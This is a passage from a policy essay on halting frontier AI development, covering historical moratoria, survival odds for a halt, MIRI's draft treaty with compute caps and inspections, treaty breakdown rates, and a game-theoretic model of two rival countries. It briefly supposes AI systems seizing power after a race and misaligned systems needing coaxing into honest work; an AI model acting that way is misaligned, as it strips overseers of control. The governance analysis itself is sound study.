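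The house fire analogy also takes for granted Krueger's view that AI is an emergency, which is the main point in dispute, whereas people rarely disagree about whether a house is on fire. A country that secretly continued AI development might gain a decisive advantage, but nobody benefits from keeping their own house on fire after the neighbours have put theirs out. Firefighters do act first, but they rely on plans and equipment prepared before the fire.

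The most practical difference is that a global halt needs governments to sign an agreement, while the owner of a burning house can act alone. Governments may not sign without knowing how they can get out of the agreement. Krueger acknowledges this possibility, saying he isn't very concerned about what comes after a pause "unless this sort of uncertainty stops the pause from occurring".

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that governments are likely to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their assessment of AI will probably change faster than their views on most other policies. A government without a way out is also more likely to cheat. But the paper's survey of major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer gives Krueger some support. None of these treaties sets out particular conditions under which the entire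 treaty would lapse, though most explain how a single country can leave.

Governments may therefore be willing to stop without agreeing on what comes next, as long as each can withdraw. The survey suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, so if an outsider had just acquired enough chips, the remaining parties could respond before it overtook them. A withdrawal clause makes it easier for countries both to sign and to abandon the halt, so advocates have to design it before the halt begins.

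### Three moratoria that began without a full plan

Halting research first and settling the rules later has precedents. Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and some genetic experiments, and concludes that restraint is common. Most of her examples are slow or partial restrictions. Three moratoria are closer to what Krueger has in mind because people stopped an activity while they worked out the terms for continuing it.

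**Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to prepare guidelines and called for an international meeting early the following year, but they did not say what would make those experiments safe.

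About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that researchers should still avoid the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the letter, and began to relax them a few years later as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not occur.

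The pause on recombinant DNA research is the example that best supports Krueger's case. As with AI, some of the field's leading researchers raised the alarm before any disaster, about a danger that nobody could measure. They stopped with little planned beyond a meeting, and that meeting, at Asilomar, produced a workable way to end the pause. The example gives less support to his wish for everyone to have a say, since few people outside science took part. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own debate in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the research. The city council imposed a local moratorium and appointed a panel of residents, who recommended after several months of study that the work go ahead with some additional safeguards.

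However, the biologists had a much easier task. The moratorium covered a few types of experiment in a small field, and the biotechnology industry barely existed, so hardly anyone lost money. Researchers could weaken a bacterium, but nobody knows an equivalent way to make a superintelligent system harmless. The moratorium also had no way to detect cheating. The Soviet Union was then secretly setting up a biological weapons programme that would use the new genetics, and Western scientists did not find out until much later. That didn't ruin the moratorium, because its purpose was to prevent accidents in ordinary laboratories, but a halt to frontier AI would have to stop secret state programmes as well.

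**Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017.** Some virologists alter viruses to learn how they might become more infectious or deadly. After safety lapses at US government laboratories, the White House announced in October 2014 that the government would stop funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy for reviewing these experiments.

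An advisory board and the National Academies held public discussions, and a consulting firm prepared a long study of the risks and benefits. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel would review risky proposals before the government funded them. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, just over three years after it began.

The officials who started the pause on gain-of-function research had chosen a process for ending it, but not the standard that experiments would have to meet. This worked in that the process finished and funding resumed, but the dispute continued, partly because scientists could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

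An AI halt would raise similar problems of definition, because a method that makes a model more useful may also make it more dangerous. But the US government could stop most of the virus research by withholding grants, and only about 20 projects lost funding at first. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so governments would need new laws to stop them. The pause on virus research also did not bind laboratories abroad. If another country had continued the research, it would have risked accidents, but it would have had little chance of gaining permanent power over everyone else.

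**Nuclear tests, 1958–1961.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to begin talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. No treaty bound them, and the diplomats were to work out inspections and permanent terms during the moratorium.

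They failed to do so. Scientists could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the governments disagreed about how many inspections each would allow on its territory. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no commitment, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and tested a weapon two days later. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September.

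Of the three cases, this one is the most like an international halt to AI. Rival states each feared that the other would get ahead, the halt did not bind outsiders, and a government could secretly prepare to resume testing. The Soviet Union had evidently done so, because it carried out more than 50 tests in little over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. In this case, testing did become more intense after the halt collapsed than it had been before, as critics of an AI pause predict for AI. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

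In other respects, a halt could be harder to maintain for AI. Other countries could detect a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run inside a data centre produces no comparable signal. Both sides also had enough weapons to deter an attack, so the Soviet Union gained some military advantage by resuming tests first but could not win outright. If the fears about superintelligence are correct, a country that broke an AI halt might leave the others no time to respond.

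The moratorium's failure did not prevent a later agreement. The three governments kept negotiating, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on how to inspect them. This time they also agreed in advance on terms of withdrawal, which let any party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

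## What a stable halt would consist of

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 lasted almost three years but was never stable, because any of the three governments could resume testing at short notice. A halt to frontier AI development could be unstable in the same way. Officials would spend their time watching for a rival to restart and could hardly plan for the next decade.

Stabilisation means that restraint holds year after year, with risk low enough that people can plan without treating the situation as an emergency. That risk includes both a breakdown of the halt and harm from AI systems still in use. Krueger's argument for stopping first and planning later works only if the halt lasts long enough for people to plan.

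Governments or companies could announce a pause in an afternoon, but stabilisation is a condition they might reach months or years later, once inspectors had found the chips and governments had reason to trust the inspections. A permanent ban wouldn't necessarily be stable, because it could collapse within a year, and a stable halt could have an end that everyone had agreed on. Stabilisation doesn't require a solution to alignment, which researchers could still be looking for. Finding one wouldn't make the world stable either, since a careless developer could ignore it.

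### Where the idea comes from

For years MIRI has talked about ending the "acute risk period", the time in which someone might destroy the world soon after learning how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. A 2017 fundraising appeal described how humanity might get through this period by having developers build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed to end the danger. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* later explained that this was a way things might go well, and that MIRI had no plan to build AGI itself. Developers would still have to make alignment their top priority. Minimizing the system's abilities would help because each extra ability adds another way to fail.

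MIRI's 2017 approach needed alignment first, since only an aligned system could safely end the acute risk period. By 2024 MIRI had more hope that governments would act, and thought humanity might take on "a new megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". Under a halt, governments would instead stabilise the situation first, which would give researchers time to work on alignment.

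In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sets a broader goal. He considers everything that might cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, including AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He argues that the first task is to reach "existential security", where the total risk is low and stays low. People could then begin a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and avoid irreversible decisions until they had a good answer.

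Ord's order of tasks is a reply to the destination question. People don't have to agree on a final goal before they are safe, because safety gives them time to choose one. But existential security requires much more than a halt could provide. A stable halt would control one danger for some decades, which might be long enough to choose the next step but not to decide what humanity should ultimately become.

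*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three co-authors, sets out three phases for AI, called safety, stability and flourishing. In the first, countries adopt laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they create an international system, including a treaty and a joint research laboratory, so that rivalry or secret development doesn't undo the first phase. In the third, researchers develop a science of intelligence that would let them build very powerful AI under human control. Separating safety from stability makes sense because a country that restricted its own companies would face growing pressure to lift the restrictions if its rivals carried on.

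*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, makes a similar division. If an AI system had already caused an emergency, governments would deal with that first. A short-term pause of months to years would follow, which might cover only the United States if its lead were large enough. Governments would use the pause to build what they needed for a long-term moratorium. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, published in April 2026, a stable moratorium would have to cover all forms of dangerous AI activity and be lasting, global and enforceable.

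### Stability as a matter of degree

No halt would meet those requirements perfectly, so it is more useful to ask how likely one is to survive. Suppose a halt has the same chance *p* of breaking down each year. It survives one year with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* years with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
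| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

A halt with a 5% risk of collapsing each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 36% chance of lasting 20. Whether that is stable enough depends on how much time people need. Someone who thinks researchers have almost solved alignment might be satisfied with the five-year odds.

Several dangers contribute to *p*. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a member's cheating ends the halt, a 2% chance that a member openly withdraws, and a 2% chance that an outsider catches up. If these risks are independent, the halt has only a 30% chance of lasting 20 years. Eliminating one of them, such as cheating, raises that to 45%, so the halt would still probably fail within that time.

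In reality *p* would change over time. It might be high in the first months, while inspectors were still looking for chips, and rise again later if better methods shortened the time available to respond to a violation. A halt with a constant yearly risk will eventually fail, however small the risk. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the halt has a 36% chance of never failing. With a constant 5% risk, it has the same chance of lasting 20 years.

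Nobody knows *p* in advance, either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, but the chance of the halt lasting 20 years is 48%, compared with 36% if *p* were known to be 5%, because a halt of the more durable kind usually survives. A halt that lasts that long has about an 84% chance of being the durable kind. Governments would therefore learn how stable their halt was partly by living under it, and would know least at the beginning, when they had to decide how much to rely on it.

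### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed design for a long halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It contains a full draft text with commentary, and the drafters describe its numbers as best guesses. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. The two would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

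Governments would begin by finding the chips. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to put every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into data centres it had declared to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were. Inspectors would start with clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which they hope to register on the first day, since satellites can spot the buildings and power lines. Smaller clusters are much harder to find. An appendix to the draft allows until the second year to register those with 16 chips, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic.

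Inspectors would also monitor chip factories to make sure new chips went straight to declared data centres. This is practical because few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. If a factory couldn't be monitored, it would have to stop making AI chips.

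The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission. Many existing models are above the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using such models, but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to any of them. For most purposes, the best general-purpose AI available would be whatever existed when the halt began.

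The limit of 16 chips outside monitored data centres follows from the training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use to a cheater unless they could connect it to many others. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

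Inside the declared data centres, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure the chips' power use, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Security features built into the chips might eventually allow remote monitoring, but the drafters think robust ones would take another two to five years to develop.

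This ceiling on compute, like any fixed one, would weaken as training methods improved. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, so after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what once took about 8 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous. The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across many scattered clusters, and better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

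For the medium-sized runs that need approval, developers could use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. Inspectors would read the training code beforehand and refuse approval if the code used any unlisted technique. Finding one would also suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

The United States and China would do most of the verification with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would give both countries everything it collected. They could also interview researchers and track where former AI developers worked. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum. A country with a suspicious site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's demand.

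Under the current draft, however, the council would have to approve each of these surprise inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country could still gather intelligence, but it could not use the agreement to insist on looking inside the building. This is a serious weakness, since each country would worry most about a secret advance by the other.

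Countries would normally respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes against AI facilities, and members would agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression. A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters found no earlier treaty with a withdrawal clause that went so far. They also point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The clause might restrain a small country that depended on imported chips, but the United States or China would be unlikely to comply.

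Because governments aren't ready to sign anything like this, the drafters describe one way to build up to it:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, warn each other before large training runs, and set up secure channels between officials.
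3. They negotiate the limits and test the inspections.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on the problems that prevent the safe development of superintelligence.
6. They build it and keep the safeguards in place.

The "incident line" that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one item in the second stage. A gradual start could make the eventual halt more stable, since governments would test the inspections before having to depend on them. But companies would continue to develop AI and buy chips during the first three stages, so the halt might begin with more dangerous models and more hardware to find. The draft's final goal is safe superintelligence, but it describes the last two stages in only a few lines.

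### Why the drafters allow for decades

The agreement has no end date, although countries could lift its restrictions once they considered development safe enough. The drafters chose this mainly because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be or how to be confident in a proposed solution. Governments can end a long agreement early, but a short one might expire before researchers are ready.

The drafters also expect other problems, including mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power, to take years to solve even if alignment turns out to be easy. And they don't trust the idea of shortening the pause by having AI systems do alignment research. Early AGI might not be capable enough to solve the hardest problems, while a more capable system would be more dangerous to build. In either case, researchers would need the system to be aligned already, or would have to get honest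 work out of a misaligned one.

These are good reasons to make a long halt possible, but they don't show that it will have to be long. One critic accepted that a halt might need to last for decades but denied that it definitely would. The length matters for stability. If the yearly risk of collapse is 2%, a halt has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 55% chance of lasting 30. If people could safely end the halt after ten years, continuing it for another 20 would add a considerable risk of collapse. Societies have also struggled for thousands of years with concentrated power, one of the other problems listed, and a halt that had to wait for a solution might never end.

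### Four trajectories

MIRI's preference for a halt rests partly on a comparison with other possible futures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four trajectories:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, which the agenda calls an off switch, and probably use it later.
- **US national project.** The American government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
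- **Light touch.** Governments leave most decisions to companies, as they largely did when MIRI wrote its summary in April 2026.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Rival countries keep AI weak by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

The agenda rates each trajectory on the risks of losing control of AI, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and "lock-in", where a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

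| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI rejects the national project because it would mean racing to build AI before anyone knew how to control it. Even if the United States won, MIRI expects the AI systems would end up with the power. The light-touch approach has the same problem with control, and companies might also release models that help terrorists make biological weapons. MIRI also doubts that the light-touch approach could last, because governments will want more influence as AI becomes more important to their armed forces.

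Threats of sabotage might slow development without much cooperation. But each country would need to see what its rivals were doing and be able to disrupt it before they gained a decisive advantage, and a mistake could start a war. If countries tried to reduce that danger by giving one another access to their data centres, the arrangement would gradually become more like an off switch.

The ratings are the team's judgments and follow mostly from the descriptions of the trajectories. Someone who thinks developers can probably align superintelligence would rate the first column differently, and much of the case for a halt depends on that column. The rows are also not directly comparable, because the low ratings in the first row apply only to a halt that works. If the halt broke down, the world would probably move to one of the other trajectories and take on its risks. At a yearly breakdown risk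 of 2%, a halt would have a 45% chance of breaking down within 30 years.

The agenda also lists disadvantages of a halt: it would be hard to implement, it would delay the benefits of AI, and it is "not a complete strategy". The team largely leaves the question of how humanity would resume development afterward to the future. Since a halt also lacks support for now, MIRI's immediate request is for countries to build the off switch. People who disagree about the danger could support this because it would let them postpone the decision to stop. They would still have to decide who could use the switch, and on what evidence.

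### Objections to the design

The restrictions on research are the hardest part of MIRI's draft to define. The draft prohibits or controls improvements that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", but often nobody can tell beforehand what an improvement will lead to. A reader summarised the relevant article as setting up a committee to decide what counts as forbidden research. One of the drafters admitted they didn't yet have good answers about its details.

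The drafters respond that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. They also expect few people to need close attention, estimating that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development.

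Nuclear weapons research began inside secret government programmes, while AI companies and universities have published their methods for years, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The drafters also cite American export rules that held back private use of cryptography until 1996. That precedent is less encouraging than they suggest, because the government relaxed the rules once businesses needed strong encryption for online commerce, and AI research would have even more commercial value. Restrictions on AI research could still slow progress a lot by ending open publication and large-scale funding, but they would be much less effective against a small group working on a new kind of AI that needed only ordinary computers.

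Other critics think the 16-chip limit is too strict. One calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training run of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, he suggested allowing 64 chips. Even if training methods became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years to reach the 2025 frontier.

The drafters want to keep people below 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/500 of the compute in the run used for comparison. On their assumptions about speed, 64 chips would reach that ceiling in about six months, so a group could break the rule with equipment it was allowed to own. The dispute is therefore mostly about the ceiling. If 10²⁴ FLOP is the right place to stop, the limit on chips makes sense, and the drafters think it may even have to fall to eight. But they also say that clusters of fewer than 100 chips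 may be quite difficult to find. If inspectors can't enforce the limit, it would mostly restrain people who didn't intend to cheat.

The objection with the widest political appeal is that enforcement would concentrate power. Governments would know where all the important chips were and would track people with certain skills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that someone could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because, if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Limits on the authorities' powers and supervision by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse under the agreement.

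This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, the halt would create new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that wasn't going to happen. The draft also gives other countries little protection against the United States and China, which could amend the agreement for everyone while the remaining members could only make recommendations. The council would review any military strike afterward, but because it decides by consensus, it apparently couldn't condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's consent. The two countries could admit more members to the council, but each new member would get a veto, including over inspections. That would make the council harder for the two countries to abuse, but also slower to act against a country that was cheating.

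## How long a halt could hold

MIRI designed its draft agreement to last for decades if necessary. Four things would weaken it, or any other halt, over time. Governments may fall out or lose interest. A member may secretly resume development. Chips may keep accumulating, so that whoever resumes can advance faster than before. Researchers may also find better algorithms for training and running models, so that a dangerous system needs less compute.

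These forces strengthen one another. For example, better algorithms make a small hidden cluster more useful, and the fear of hidden clusters gives governments a reason to abandon the halt.

### How earlier agreements ended

Scott Alexander thinks political breakdown is the biggest risk of going too slowly. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he describes the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China deal, which he helped write. He predicts that the agreement would probably collapse if the two countries did nothing with it for fifty years, and he wants them to get what they need from it within a decade or two. His evidence is the record of arms control, which varies a lot.

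| Agreement | Took effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships and aircraft carriers) | August 1923 | Japan gave notice in December 1934; ended in December 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (missile defences) | October 1972 | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting chemicals) | January 1989 | Still in force |
| START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | December 1994 | Expired on schedule in December 2009 |
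| New START (its successor) | February 2011 | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | The United States left in May 2018 |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, because two rivals accepted detailed limits and elaborate inspections. The treaty ran its full 15 years, although the Soviet Union collapsed before it took effect. But Russia suspended its participation in New START during the war in Ukraine, alleging American violations, and the two countries had no replacement ready when that treaty expired. Good inspections could not have settled their dispute, which was mostly about Ukraine.

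The Iran deal also collapsed despite inspections. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied when President Trump withdrew. Negotiators had set the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by early 2023 American officials estimated that it would need less than two weeks. The collapse left other countries with less warning than before the deal, though Iran might have reached the same point sooner without it.

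The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers. A limit on compute could similarly push AI developers toward better algorithms. The treaty also allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and many Japanese officers resented it. A halt that froze China a few months behind the United States might cause similar resentment. Alexander expects the opposite for Plan A, because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

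The Montreal Protocol has lasted almost 38 years, and its members have tightened it several times. Chemical companies found substitutes for the banned substances fairly cheaply, so few countries had much to gain by cheating. When someone did cheat, the others had time to respond because the ozone layer could survive a few years of violations. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterward. Frontier AI has no cheap substitute, and taking a few years to stop a violation might be far too slow.

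If Japan's notice, Russia's suspension and the two American withdrawals count as breakdowns, these six agreements had four in about 108 combined years of operation, or 3.7% a year. At that rate, a halt would have a 69% chance of lasting ten years and a 47% chance of lasting 20. Six hand-picked agreements can't support a precise figure. The true rate for AI could easily be higher, since the halt would hold back something more valuable than battleships, or lower if governments came to fear AI as much as they fear nuclear war.

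### What piles up during a halt

Overhang is the unused compute and better algorithms that accumulate during a halt and allow a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth for the largest models at about fivefold a year.

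Suppose that during a three-year halt, the available compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The first training run afterward could use 64 times as much compute as the last run before the halt, and use it 27 times as efficiently, so its effective compute would be about 1,700 times as large. Without a halt, developers would also have reached that level in three years, but they would have built and studied several models along the way.

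This jump isn't inevitable. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, although they would still want some to serve customers. Governments could also raise the limits in small steps if the halt ends by agreement, but if it collapses, developers can use everything they have at once.

Chips are easier to limit than ideas, so how long a halt could hold depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers measure this by how much less compute a given level of capability takes each year, and their estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' test results with their training compute and release dates, gives a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. For the models with the most efficient algorithms, its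 central estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much extra compute alone improves a model, since researchers credit the rest of the improvement to algorithms.

The gains may also be much smaller for anyone with few chips. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares that estimate with experiments on small models and finds that at 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain over the decade might be only twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year. Much of the progress came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps large models far more than small ones. Smaller gains would help inspectors, but 10¹⁶ FLOP is a hundred-millionth of MIRI's proposed ceiling, so the result may not apply to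 a hidden cluster large enough to be a concern.

Suppose a cheater has a thousandth of the compute that a dangerous system would take today. The time until better algorithms make up the difference depends heavily on which estimate is right:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until a thousandth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 23 |
| 2 times | 10 |
| 3 times | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 3.9 |
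| 9 times | 3.1 |
| 40 times | 1.9 |

All of these rates come from years when researchers could test their ideas on ever larger computers, which a halt would prevent. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to scale or compute, but gave no evidence for the figure. If a halt stopped that share of progress, a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to about 1.1 times, and making up the thousandfold difference would take more than 60 years. Another reader feared that someone would discover an entirely new method that worked on modest hardware, and past averages are little help in estimating how likely that is.

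### A model of two countries that stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds foreign rivals to an earlier model of a single company and its regulator, and asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to halt. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, but four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year.

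The model's hazard equation gives the danger of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, at any moment:

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h*(*F*) is the danger of having systems of capability *F* in use, *v* is the speed at which capability is rising, and *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step upward, since nobody yet knows how the next model will behave. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual level adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. During a halt *v* is zero, so only the danger from existing systems remains, and it falls as researchers learn. Adding up *λ* over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

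In the model, overhang speeds up development after a halt. The leader would need 18 months to get from 0 to 1 without a halt, about 11 after a 12-month halt and 6.5 after a 24-month halt. A halt still makes the outcome safer if both countries spend it on safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 80% if they race, 27% after a 12-month halt and 7% after a 24-month halt. But these figures assume that the first country to finish can also prevent a catastrophe in the other. If the follower's programme also has to run to completion, the probability of catastrophe after a 24-month halt is 79%.

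#### Why the response window shrinks

The response window is the time the other parties have to respond to a secret advance before it becomes decisive. When the follower makes the advance, Gan measures the window by how long the follower would take to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. Each month this second source, which Gan calls diffusion, closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap in capability. If the follower's own research has a constant speed, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, the follower catches up in

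*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy, so catching up takes longer than the leader's apparent lead. In the main example diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months.

Now suppose that both countries stop, and the follower secretly resumes later. The gap is exactly what it was on the first day of the halt, but the follower has more chips. After two years its research capacity is four times as large. It still has the same distance to cover and now covers it faster:

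| Months since the halt began | Months the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The leader could look at the rival's best model every year, see no change, and be steadily running out of time.

#### When the agreement stops being worthwhile

Whether the countries keep their agreement depends on what they would gain by breaking it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both stop, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Each payoff combines the chance of survival, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of development. Both countries would rather stop together than race, but each would do even better by cheating undetected.

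Monitoring can change that. A country that the other catches in time falls back into the race and gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* = 3.2 − 2.2 × *q*

on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying once *q* reaches about 32%. The inspectors can therefore be fairly bad at their job and still deter a government that calculates this way. But if a government cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time.

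The inspectors have to reach that 32% within the response window, so they must work harder, at greater cost, as the window shrinks. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since that is all it gains by stopping instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the required monitoring reaches that limit when the window is 6.89 months long, 18.9 months into the halt. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

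The date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the main example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Restarting after an alarm takes one month | month 14.8 |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
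| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | it never starts |

At half the cost, the agreement doesn't break down in month 31.8, since so little of the planned 36-month halt remains by then that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. The game therefore no longer applies. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, but it doesn't affect how fast a cheater could advance.

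#### How much weight the dates can bear

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost for illustration. Like his earlier model, this one uses several inputs from the AI Futures Project, including the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. Where his results agree with that group's worries about long halts, they therefore don't independently confirm them.

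The risks in the game are also lower than those in the rest of the model. When Gan uses the higher risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At the start, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart development, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After six months of safety research, the danger has fallen enough to make the threat credible. If he assumes that a single country developing at full speed runs a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the countries gain so little by stopping that the agreement lasts about three days.

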